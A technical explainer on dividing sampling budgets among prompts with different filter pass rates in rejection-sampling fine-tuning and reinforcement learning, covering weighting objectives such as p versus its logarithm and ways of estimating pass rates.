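# Allocating sample budgets across prompts with very different filter pass rates

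## Filters, pass rates and what equal sampling does

A language model's output is partly random, so sampling twice from the same prompt will usually produce two different responses, one of which may be much better than the other. Two common techniques use this variation. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples many responses, keeps those that pass some check, and trains the model on them to make similar responses more likely. In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

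Sampling the same number of responses for every prompt is wasteful when prompts differ a lot in difficulty. If a model solves one problem on half its tries and another on one try in a hundred, equal sampling produces many correct responses to the first and quite possibly none to the second. The allocation problem is how to divide the samples among prompts more effectively.

### From draws to training data

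In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as Lambert (2026) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer picks a set of prompts, commonly those from an earlier stage of training, and samples a fixed number of responses to each from the current model. A reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like a response, scores them all. The developer keeps the responses with the highest scores and trains on them with the same loss as in ordinary supervised training. The name comes from a statistical method for sampling from a complicated distribution by drawing samples from a simpler one and rejecting those that fail a test. Here the simpler distribution is the current model, and the complicated one is good responses to the prompt. Best-of-n sampling selects responses in the same way but doesn't train on them.

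Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of this method in *Llama 2*. They sampled K responses per prompt, trained on the best one, and repeated the round with the updated model. They also plotted the best and median reward among up to 100 responses. The median stayed flat as they sampled more, but the best kept rising, so sampling more than once gives a better response to train on.

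A *draw* is one response sampled from the model for one prompt, and budgets are counted in draws. A *filter* accepts or rejects a draw using one or more checks, all of which the draw must pass. A check can be a program that compares an answer with the known solution, or a minimum reward score. The *pass rate* p of a prompt is the probability that one draw for it passes the filter. Filters sometimes accept bad draws or reject good ones, so p can differ from the true success rate q, the probability that a draw is good.

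Filtering and ranking are often combined. *SlimSearcher* (2026), a paper on training web-search agents, runs each query four times, discards the wrong runs, and keeps the correct run with the lowest total use of tool calls and text. This is filtered best-of-n, which, unlike plain best-of-n, can return nothing, because every run may fail the filter.

Lambert reports that successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt and warns that too few make training biased or noisy. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the report on a model for robots and other physical agents, used only four per query. Its pipeline still produced about a million examples, which implies a pool of at least 250,000 queries. A developer with that many queries can tolerate losing the hard ones, at least if it doesn't matter which queries are missing from the data.

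### Several checks, one pass rate

Filters now tend to combine several checks. *ActICL* (2026), a paper on agents that gather their own context before answering, keeps a run only if its tool calls are valid, its resource use stays within limits, its final context is admissible and its answer is fully correct. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewards a multiple-choice answer only if it picks the right option and follows the requested format, which is one of 58.

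Suppose a filter has three checks and each passes 80% of sampled responses. If the checks are independent, the joint pass rate p is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. It is 0.8 if all three reject exactly the same responses, and 0.4 if no two reject the same response. So the three separate rates only determine p to within a factor of two.

Two studies tested whether a model's failures on different constraints are independent. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested 14 models on conversations in which the final response had to satisfy every constraint at once. All 14 succeeded more often than they would have if failures were independent, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. They suggest that some tasks are hard on every constraint, so failures are concentrated in those tasks. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions,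 But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints at a time and found that failures were nearly independent. The correlation between two constraints failing averaged +0.067, where 1 would mean that they always fail together.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies looked across many tasks, but p depends on whether the checks agree across repeated draws for one prompt. In a sampling pipeline, a task that is hard on every constraint would just be a prompt with a low pass rate. Neither study settles whether the checks agree within a prompt, so it seems safer to count the draws that pass every check than to multiply the checks' separate pass rates.

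Multiplying average pass rates can also underestimate how often all constraints are met together. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models satisfied each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, but $0.41^8$ is only 0.08%. Much of the difference comes from pooling strong models with weak ones. If one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another 2%, their average is 41%, but the first meets all eight in 17% of its attempts, so the pair averages about 8%. Averaging over easy and hard prompts has the same effect.

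The pass rate also depends on the model's settings and on how strict the filter is. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) generated reasoning for a range of prompt collections and filtered it in three stages, the last of which kept only samples that an AI judge gave top marks on all five of its scales. With the generating model at high reasoning effort, they kept 95,585 samples from 105,120 prompts (91%) in FLAN, a general collection, but only 30 from 1,462 prompts (2%) in AnswerCarefully, a set of safety-related instructions. At medium effort, the same 1,462 prompts gave 1,230 usable samples.

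### Three prompts, 64 draws each

For one prompt with pass rate p, and draws that are independent of each other, the arithmetic is short:

- n draws give $np$ accepted responses on average.
- The chance of at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$, because getting none requires all n draws to fail.
- The first acceptance takes $1/p$ draws on average.

At p = 0.01, the first acceptance takes 100 draws on average, but 100 draws produce no acceptances 37% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one acceptance requires 299 draws.

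Now take three prompts with pass rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and give each of them 64 draws.

| Pass rate | Accepted, on average | Share of accepted responses | Chance of none | Draws to first acceptance, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 82% | practically 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 16% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 2% | 53% | 100 |

Each of the three prompts received 64 of the 192 draws, but the easiest supplies 82% of the samples that pass, and the hardest is more likely than not to supply none. A developer who trains on every passing sample therefore trains mostly on a problem the model already solves half the time. Researchers have measured the same bias towards easy questions in published datasets.

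*Coverage* is the share of prompts with at least one accepted response. In the example, equal sampling covers about 2.5 of the three prompts on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used the word in this sense when they studied how many problems a model solves at least once as the number of draws grows. They estimated coverage at k draws from a larger batch of N. If C of the N draws for a prompt passed, the chance that a random k of them include a pass is

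$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

and the average of this over all prompts is the estimated coverage. One pass in 64 draws, for instance, gives 25% at k = 16.

Their figures also show how widely pass rates can vary. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one draw each and 7.1% with 10,000. If the pass rate had been 0.02% on every problem, 10,000 draws would have solved 86% of them. The average must therefore have come from a small number of problems that the model could sometimes solve, while it had almost no chance on most of the others. This makes an average pass rate a poor guide to how many draws a particular prompt needs.

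### KL divergence

Counting accepted responses leaves out how different they are from what the model would ordinarily write. The usual measure of this is the *KL divergence* between the distribution of selected responses and the model's original distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{selected}}\,\|\,P_{\text{original}})=\sum_y P_{\text{selected}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{selected}}(y)}{P_{\text{original}}(y)}$$

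The divergence is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each response y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model gives two answers to a prompt with probability 0.5 each, and selection changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if selection had changed nothing. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats, so their order matters.

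*Optimization pressure* here means how strongly selection favours samples that pass the filter or get a high reward score, and KL divergence measures it. In the reinforcement learning they ran alongside rejection sampling, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, partly for stability and partly because a model that moves far from its starting point can get high scores from the reward model but low ones from people.

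### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence on allocation comes from reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, where a program marks each response right or wrong and the model trains on those marks. One popular method, GRPO, draws a group of responses for each prompt and scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every response passes or every response fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* draws 16 responses per prompt and leaves groups with identical rewards out of the update.

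In the three-prompt example, a group of 16 is almost certain to contain both passes and failures at p = 0.5. The chance is 81% at p = 0.1 and 15% at p = 0.01. So equal sampling wastes draws here as well, and it does so at every update because the changed model needs fresh draws. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyzes the problem using the variance of each prompt's gradient estimate, which is a measure of how noisy the training signal from its draws is.

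Not all of the findings carry over, because a prompt that the model always gets right is useless for GRPO but supplies the most data in rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### What an allocation can change

The sample allocation can change which prompts appear in the selected data, how much weight each prompt has, and how strongly selection acts on each prompt's samples.

Prompts can drop out by chance or because a rule excludes them. The pipeline in *EmbodiedMind* (2026) excludes any prompt with no successful draws as far beyond the model's current ability. That may be true of some prompts, but the model can solve the prompt with p = 0.01, which would still be excluded 53% of the time after 64 draws. *SlimSearcher* keeps only queries with at least one success and one failure in four runs. The three example prompts would pass that filter 88%, 34% and 4% of the time. *Turing LLM Post-Training*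 requires at least two successes and two failures from four or more draws. With exactly four draws, the hardest prompt would pass about once in 1,700 attempts.

A selection rule that doesn't depend on the prompt can have the same effect. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Taking the best response to each prompt gives one training example per prompt, but taking the five best responses overall gives two for one prompt and none for another, whose best response scored only 0.6.

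A prompt's weight in training depends on how many of its responses are accepted, unless the developer adjusts the mix afterwards. Liu and colleagues, for example, repeated their small AnswerCarefully set 16 times in the training mix. Repetition is an easy way to raise a prompt's weight, but it adds no new responses and can't help a prompt that has no accepted ones.

How strongly selection shifts a prompt's outputs away from the original model depends on how the extra draws are used. Best-of-n keeps only the top-scoring draw, so a prompt with 64 draws shifts further than one with four. When a filter keeps every response that passes, the shift depends on the pass rate p, because the filter discards 99% of the model's responses at p = 0.01 but only half at p = 0.5. More draws then produce more accepted responses from the same distribution, unless a later step selects among them.

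## Deciding how much each prompt should count in training

With equal sampling, the easiest of the three example prompts produces 82% of the accepted responses, but its weight in training also depends on how the loss averages those responses. The number of draws per prompt and the averaging rule together determine the objective, the quantity that training increases.

### Three averaging rules and their objectives

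Training on a response y changes the model's parameters in the direction that makes y more likely. This direction is $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives y and the gradient $\nabla$ is the direction of steepest increase. The pass rate p is the sum of $\pi(y)$ over all responses that pass, and $\nabla\pi(y)=\pi(y)\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, so

$$\nabla p=\sum_{y\text{ passes}}\pi(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y).$$

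This is the average push from a single draw, if a rejected draw counts as zero.

If a developer samples n responses to every prompt and trains on the pooled responses that pass, each prompt contributes $n\nabla p$ to the update on average, where p is the prompt's pass rate. Since n is the same for every prompt, the total update follows, on average, the gradient of the average pass rate across prompts. Dividing by the total number of accepted responses only changes the size of the step.

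Now suppose the developer keeps drawing responses for each prompt until m have passed, then averages the gradients of their log-probabilities. Each accepted response is a draw from the model's distribution restricted to passing responses, so it has probability $\pi(y)/p$. The expected gradient is therefore $\nabla p/p$, which is the gradient of $\ln p$. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* It holds for any quota m, because a larger m only makes the average less noisy.

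A developer can also take a fixed n draws and average the accepted ones within each prompt. If at least one draw passes, the average push is again $\nabla p/p$. If none passes, it is zero. Multiplying by the chance of at least one acceptance gives

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

With one draw, the weight on $\nabla p$ is 1, as with pooling. As the number of draws n grows, the weight approaches $1/p$, as with a quota. At p = 0.01, the chance of at least one acceptance in 8 draws is 7.7%, so the weight is 0.077/0.01, or about 7.7. With 64 draws the weight is about 47, and its limit is 100.

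| Weight on ∇p | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, equal draws | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging within prompts, 8 draws | 2.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Averaging within prompts, 64 draws | 2.0 | 10.0 | 47 |
| Quota | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |

The weight in the GRPO row, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Davis and Recht show that the matching objective is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Unlike the other weights, the GRPO weight rises again for very easy prompts, and at p = 0.99 it is about 10, the same as at p = 0.01.

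One common shortcut is to keep a single accepted response per prompt, picked at random, which has the same average effect as averaging over all the accepted responses for that prompt. Another is to keep at most four. With 64 draws per prompt, this gives the three prompts weights in the ratio 1 : 4.8 : 8, which lies between pooling and averaging. These comparisons ignore response length, but a loss that averages over tokens gives longer responses more weight.

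Within-prompt averaging also has a simple interpretation in terms of coverage. Its weight equals $1+(1-p)+\dots+(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is the derivative of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one of k draws passes, so this rule increases coverage at every number of draws from 1 to n, with less emphasis on larger numbers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, MaxRL, on this sum. The practical version also subtracts the average push of all n draws to reduce noise, and skips prompts with no success. As a result, n draws give the weight that the formula assigns to n − 1.

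$\nabla p$ is usually small for a hard prompt, which offsets much of the weight of 100. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write each prompt's update as a factor times the difference between the average gradients of its passing and failing responses. For plain p the factor is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 for the three prompts. For $\ln p$ it is $1-p$, or 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. If the gradient differences are of similar size, the logarithm brings the prompts' influence within a factor of two of each other, while plain p gives the hardest prompt a twenty-fifth of the easiest one's influence.

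These gradients are exact only for the model that produced the draws. Reinforcement learning takes fresh draws as the model changes, but a round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning may take many steps on the same draws. Training on a prompt's accepted responses reduces the KL divergence from the distribution of passing responses to the model, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that, at the starting model, gradient descent on this divergence is the same as gradient ascent on $\ln p$. In fine-tuning, then, each prompt's weight is its share of the training examples. Pooling keeps the unequal shares that equal sampling produces, while a quota gives each of the three prompts a third. The shares stay fixed for the whole round, even if the model masters the easiest prompt early.

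### What unequal budgets do to the objective

The effect of giving one prompt more draws depends on what the developer divides by.

| Treatment of a prompt's accepted responses | Average push | Effect of more draws |
|---|---|---|
| Add them up (pooling) | $n\nabla p$ | Weight grows in proportion |
| Divide by the number of draws | $\nabla p$ | Less noise, same objective |
| Divide by the number accepted | $\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\nabla p$ | Weight rises towards $1/p$ |

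Under pooling, a prompt's weight is its number of draws. If the developer splits the 192 draws in proportion to $1/p$, the three prompts get about 4, 17 and 171. Each produces about two accepted responses on average, and training on the pooled data follows the gradient of $\ln p$ instead of the gradient of $p$.

Dividing by the number of draws keeps the objective the same when the budget changes. Formulas that allocate draws to minimise noise depend on this.

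Under within-prompt averaging, an unequal budget gives prompts different objectives, because each prompt's sum over k stops at its own number of draws. This can bring the prompts' relative weights closer to those under $\ln p$. With 64 draws each, the three prompts get 100%, 99.9% and 47% of the weight that $\ln p$ would give them. With 4, 17 and 171 draws, they get 94%, 83% and 82%. These percentages are closer together, which matters because a shortfall common to every prompt only changes the step size.

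In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) allocate draws to make these proportions as equal as possible. They tested the idea on an image classifier, where they could compute the exact gradient of $\ln p$. At an average of 128 draws per image, the cosine similarity between the sampled and exact gradients (1 if they point in the same direction) was 0.63 with their allocation and 0.43 with the same number of draws for every image.

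A developer can easily count a weight twice. Suppose they divide the weight of each response by its prompt's pass rate $p$, also give each prompt draws in proportion to $1/p$, and then average over all responses in the batch. The two factors multiply to $1/p^2$, so the hardest prompt's weight is 2,500 times the easiest one's instead of 50 times. Chen and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each response's weight by the average number of draws per prompt and dividing it by the number of draws for its own prompt.

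### Weighting the draws or weighting the loss

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt's weight as the product of a sampling factor and a loss factor. To give a prompt a weight of $1/p$, a developer can draw the same number of responses for every prompt and multiply the loss on accepted responses by $1/p$, draw responses in proportion to $1/p$ with no multiplier, or use a factor of $1/\sqrt p$ in both the sampling and the loss.

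For the example prompts and 192 draws, the choices look like this:

| Where the weight goes | Draws | Loss multipliers | Chance of no acceptance at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 64, 64, 64 | 2, 10, 100 | 53% |
| Split | 19, 41, 132 | 1.4, 3.2, 10 | 27% |
| Sampling | 4, 17, 171 | 1, 1, 1 | 18% |

All three methods have the same objective on average if the developer knows the pass rates, but they differ in how often the hardest prompt contributes anything. Repeating examples and weighting the loss only multiply the gradient from accepted responses, so neither can help a prompt that has none. With 8 draws and a multiplier of 100, the hardest prompt contributes nothing 92% of the time and a very large gradient the other 8%. Reinforcement learning can average this out over many updates, but a single round of fine-tuning can't, because the prompt is either in the dataset or missing from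 it.

In practice the developer doesn't know p and may instead use the measured rate, the number accepted divided by n. Dividing by this rate is the same as averaging the accepted responses. The weight for the hardest prompt at 8 draws then averages 7.7 instead of 100. A developer who knew p could make up the shortfall with a further multiplier, but Chen and colleagues point out that this amplifies the noise and doesn't change the chance of an empty group. For their version of the estimator, correcting the hardest prompt at 8 draws would multiply the variance by about 200.

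Applying the weight through sampling avoids these problems but leaves fewer draws for other prompts. With only four draws, even the easiest prompt has a 6% chance of producing no accepted samples. Xiong and colleagues found the pure sampling version too aggressive and mainly used the split.

Later processing can also undo or duplicate a sampling weight. In another version of their method, Xiong and colleagues cut each prompt's responses down to a small group of fixed size. This removes the weight a prompt gained from extra draws, so they propose multiplying by $1/p$ to restore it. But they also make each group half passing and half failing where possible. For a hard prompt, this raises the share of passing responses from $p$ to a half, which already supplies a factor of about $1/p$. The extra multiplier would bring the total to about $1/p^2$. Their pseudocode omits the multiplier, so it comes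 closer to $\ln p$ on hard prompts.

### Should training follow the pass rate or its logarithm?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transformations to plain p. With a single prompt, anything that raises p also raises $\ln p$. With many prompts and a flexible enough model, every version is maximized by passing every time on every prompt. They compare the choice to that between hinge loss and log loss, two standard ways to train a classifier that give similar results with enough data. They expect the best choice to vary by task, and ran no experiments.

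This argument concerns where training would end up, but real training usually stops long before the model passes every time. Until then, improving one prompt can mean improving another less. Suppose one update would raise the easiest prompt's pass rate p from 0.5 to 0.6, and another would raise the hardest prompt's from 0.01 to 0.03. The first update adds more to p (0.10 against 0.02), but the second adds more to log p (1.10 against 0.18). The first is better for someone who will ask for one response per prompt. The second is better for someone who will ask for 64 and check them, because it raises the chance of solving the hardest prompt from 47% to 86%, while the easiest is almost certain to be solved either way.

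The comparison with classifiers also seems weakest for hard prompts. Hinge loss and log loss both keep a large gradient on an example that the classifier gets badly wrong, whereas the gradient of plain p has a factor $p(1-p)$ that goes to zero along with p. Davis and Recht allow that the transformation may affect how training proceeds, and on hard prompts that effect could be most of what matters.

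Tajwar and colleagues argue that $\ln p$ is the natural objective because supervised learning already uses it. A classifier learns by maximising the log-probability of the correct label, and they treat a correct final answer as the label and the reasoning that leads to it as a hidden step. Plain $p$ is then only the first term of the series for $\ln p$. Davis and Recht had objected that $\ln p$ is a likelihood in the usual sense only when there is one correct answer. Mathematics problems often have one, if all the responses that reach it count as the same outcome. The argument is weaker for a filter that accepts anything above a minimum reward score, because no single answer is the correct one.

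Tajwar and colleagues tested MaxRL in four settings. In the first, a classifier learned to label photographs from sampled guesses, starting from a pass rate of about 0.1%. Training on plain p left pass rates below 0.3% after 1,500 steps. MaxRL approached the results of ordinary supervised training with 1,024 or more guesses per image.

In the second setting, a small model was trained on a million different mazes. RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that optimizes p itself, did worse with 128 draws per maze than MaxRL did with four. GRPO did worse with 128 draws than MaxRL did with 16. In the third setting, a model with 360 million parameters was trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for up to 50 passes.

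The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in a longer maze run with smaller batches and on GSM8K. Both experiments used 128 training draws per prompt. The PKPO method directly increases coverage at a chosen number of draws, here 16.

| Method | Mazes, 1 draw | Mazes, 256 draws | GSM8K, 1 draw | GSM8K, 1,024 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
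| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |

RLOO, which optimizes plain p directly, scored 27.5% and 48.5% on GSM8K. MaxRL did better even at one draw, which is what plain p measures. Apparently, optimizing a quantity directly is not always the best way to raise it, at least when many prompts start out hard.

The claim of a 20-fold gain comes from the fourth setting. Tajwar and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 draws per problem, and compared MaxRL with GRPO on four benchmarks. They report that the MaxRL models were 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as the GRPO models when sampling repeatedly at test time, and up to 20.5 times as efficient on four further benchmarks. These figures assume a perfect checker that picks out any correct response. They are also large partly because coverage rises slowly at large numbers of draws, so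 a gap of a few percentage points can correspond to a large ratio of draws.

Without a checker, the gains were smaller. When the most common answer among thousands of samples was used, the larger MaxRL model scored 74.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 72.4% for GRPO. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the difference was one problem. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, MaxRL raised the score from 7% to 14%.

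With 4,096 draws per problem, MaxRL solved 27 of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 23 for both GRPO and the untrained model. But on the three problems that only MaxRL solved, just 15 of its roughly 12,000 draws were correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would produce about 12 correct answers. The other two models each produced none in the same number of draws, which suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation, but this is weak evidence of a new ability.

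The results with larger models also don't settle the original dispute, because their main comparison was with GRPO, which already favours hard prompts more than plain p does. All the direct comparisons with plain p used small models.

The number of draws per prompt in training also matters. Chen and colleagues trained the same 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K with 16 draws per prompt instead of 128. MaxRL again kept far more coverage than GRPO, solving 72% of problems with 256 draws against GRPO's 51%. But the untrained model solved 84%, and PKPO, which had trailed MaxRL when both trained with 128 draws, solved 90%, though it solved only 20% with one draw against MaxRL's 33%. With 16 training draws, MaxRL gives a prompt with p = 0.01 only about 15% of the weight that $\ln p$ would, so it poorly approximates the objective that Tajwar and colleagues defend. Shifting the same total number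 of training draws towards hard prompts raised MaxRL's coverage with 256 draws by 5 points and barely changed its accuracy with one.

In a more independent test, Heckel and colleagues compared RLOO and GRPO with several weightings that favour hard prompts, including $1/p$, on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic puzzles that the model could initially solve 2.5% of the time, the $1/p$ weighting reached about 80% accuracy at one draw, while RLOO and GRPO levelled off around 74%. On mathematics problems where fine-tuned models started at 30% to 40%, all the methods finished with similar accuracy. Heckel and colleagues note that, by the later part of one of these runs, almost no prompts had low but non-zero pass rates, so the weighting had few prompts to emphasise. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on problems it generates itself, also uses MaxRL's weighting, but its early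 exploratory runs showed no large or consistent advantage in final performance.

Their theory also implies that the best weight depends on whether updates or draws are scarce. If the developer wants to reach a target pass rate in the fewest updates, GRPO's weight is optimal in their model. If the developer wants to use the fewest draws, and a prompt needs about $1/p$ draws for each success, the optimal weight is $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which is close to $1/p$ for hard prompts.

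Part of their gain may not carry over to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Their weightings also push the model away from failed responses when every draw for a prompt fails, and results got worse when they removed this. Fine-tuning on accepted responses discards the failures, so it has no equivalent. They also tested a version of the logarithmic objective based on rejection sampling, which Davis and Recht had proposed, and it did worse than the $1/p$ weighting.

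For a fine-tuning dataset, pooling is a reasonable default when most prompts have moderate pass rates and each user will take one response. The logarithm is easier to justify when many prompts have low but non-zero pass rates and someone will check several responses at the end. The logarithm also needs an accurate filter, because $1/p$ gives the most weight to prompts with low pass rates, where a few wrong acceptances can make up most of what passes.

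## Estimating pass rates before and during sampling

A developer needs each prompt's pass rate p to calculate a split such as 4, 17 and 171 draws, but can only estimate it. These estimates are least accurate for hard prompts, where an error changes the budget most.

### A pilot batch

The simplest approach is a *pilot*, a small first batch of draws for every prompt. If s of n pilot draws pass, the estimate of the pass rate p is s/n, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Reducing the standard error to half of p takes 4 draws at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.1 and 396 at p = 0.01. So a pilot large enough for the hardest of the three example prompts would use more than twice the 192 draws it was meant to help allocate.

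Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, use pilots in a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Before every 10 training steps, they draw a fixed number of responses per prompt from the current model and estimate p from them. This keeps the estimates at most 10 steps out of date, but the pilot in their main runs took 8 or 32 draws per prompt, the same number as the average budget it was used to set. They report their speed-ups in update steps, which doesn't account for the pilot's draws.

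*CurES* (2025) also starts with a small estimation stage. Its estimates become less accurate as the model trains, so the method discards them at the start of each iteration.

### When no pilot draw passes

A pilot of 8 finds no passing response 43% of the time at p = 0.1, 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. To see what such a result rules out, find the p at which 8 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

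$$(1-p)^8=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.31.$$

At 95% confidence, 0 passes out of 8 samples is compatible with any pass rate from zero to almost a third. For larger pilots with no passes, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of samples. The limit is 0.09 after 32 failures, 0.05 after 64, and 0.01 after about 300.

A plug-in rule treats the observed pass rate s/n as if it were the true rate p. If it allocates draws in proportion to 1/p, it divides by zero when no draw has passed. Yao and colleagues avoid this with a penalty that reduces a prompt's budget to zero as its estimated pass rate approaches zero. They chose this because some prompts are beyond the model and others have faulty reference answers. But a pilot of 8 draws can't distinguish these from a prompt with p = 0.05, which fails all 8 about two times out of three and then gets no further draws.

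One lucky pass doesn't fix the problem, because the smallest non-zero estimate from 8 draws is 1/8, far above the hardest prompt's 0.01.

The size of the pilot affects which prompts the model trains on. Yao and colleagues found that their method had higher training rewards than equal sampling with a pilot of 8 samples per prompt, about the same with 16, and lower with 32. They attribute this to larger pilots being more likely to find at least one correct response to a hard prompt, which moves the budget towards hard prompts. For a prompt with a 5% pass rate, the chance of at least one pass is 34% with 8 samples, 56% with 16, and 81% with 32.

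Xiong and colleagues object to two-stage methods because the pilot discards the prompts that most need draws. Their own training set has a similar gap, though, because they removed every problem that the base model failed 16 times out of 16. That excludes 44% of problems with p = 0.05 before their adaptive method runs.

A prior prevents estimates of exactly zero. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution over p, which acts like a + b earlier draws of which a passed. After s passes in n draws, the estimate is

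$$\hat p=\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}.$$

The table shows a prompt's estimated pass rate after 0 of 8 samples pass, and the number of draws a 1/p rule would then give it, relative to a prompt with an estimate of 0.5.

| Prior | Estimate after 0 of 8 | Relative draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Undefined |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.10 | 5 |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 0.038 | 13 |
| Beta(0.1, 1.9) | 0.010 | 50 |

The data are the same in every row, so the tenfold difference among the last three rows comes entirely from the prior. A developer with many prompts can fit a and b to the whole pool's pilot results, which seems better than choosing them by habit. The uniform prior is optimistic for a hard pool. After 8 failures, it implies an 88% chance of at least one pass in the next 64 draws, but a prompt with p = 0.01 has a 47% chance.

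### Running counts with decay

Reinforcement learning returns to the same prompts, so a developer can update the estimates with draws that training needs anyway. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, keep a Beta distribution for each prompt, starting from a prior Beta(α₀, β₀) that is normally uniform. When k new draws include s passes, they update it by

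$$\alpha\leftarrow\lambda\alpha+(1-\lambda)\alpha_0+s,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\lambda\beta+(1-\lambda)\beta_0+k-s,$$

and the estimate of p is α/(α + β). The decay factor λ, between 0 and 1, shrinks old counts back towards the prior, because the old draws came from an earlier version of the model. Xiong and colleagues decay the raw counts of passes and draws and add the prior at the end, which gives the same estimate.

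Decay limits how much evidence can build up. With k draws per visit, the counts level off at a total of k/(1 − λ), or 16 draws for k = 8 and λ = 0.5. Even if the model stopped changing, the three example prompts would then have average estimates of 0.50, 0.14 and 0.064. The last is six times too high, and further visits don't improve it. A larger λ reduces this error but makes the estimate slower to reflect changes in the model.

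Qu and colleagues tested the trade-off on arithmetic puzzles. Training went clearly worse with no decay (λ = 1) than with λ = 0.5, and using only the latest draws (λ = 0) also hurt it. They turned decay off for a set of competition mathematics problems, where they judged training to be more stable.

Another weakness of the decay is that it happens only when a prompt comes up for sampling. A prompt that the model last tried hundreds of steps ago keeps its old counts at full weight, even if the model has since learned to solve it. The method partly compensates by selecting prompts with a random value from each Beta distribution instead of its mean, so a prompt with few counts sometimes gets another try.

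They also prove a bound on the error. If p changes by at most δ per step and the previous error was $\epsilon_{t-1}$, then with probability at least $1-2e^{-2k\eta^2}$,

$$\epsilon_t<\lambda(\epsilon_{t-1}+\delta)+\frac{1-\lambda}{2}+\eta.$$

This bound isn't much use at realistic sample sizes. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, but with 8 draws and 95% confidence, η is 0.48, and applying the inequality repeatedly with λ = 0.5 gives a limit of about 1.5.

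The experiments are better evidence. Qu and colleagues measured Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and measured pass rates, which is 1 if both put the prompts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was above 0.5 across mathematics, puzzles and geometry, and rose during training. But they measured it on prompts the method had chosen for having predicted rates near 0.5, with 8 draws each, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method predicts pass rates for prompts with p = 0.01.

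Another version started from a pilot of 8 draws per prompt from the base model and counted each result three times. The pilot used about 60,000 draws, on top of 737,000 for training, and average accuracy hardly changed (51.7% against 51.8%). When the pilot estimates were never updated, the rank correlation fell as the model trained.

### Predicting one prompt from others

Separate counts are no help with a prompt that the model hasn't tried. In a follow-up, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, train one small network on the results from all prompts. Its inputs are an embedding of the prompt (a list of numbers that represents its text) and a variable z that summarises the recent state of training. They sample M values of z given the history H so far and average the predictions:

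$$\hat p(x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}f(x,z_i),\qquad z_i\sim P(z\mid H).$$

The network is updated with the new results after each step. If the model has improved on the prompts just sampled, z can change, which also changes the predictions for prompts that haven't been sampled for a while.

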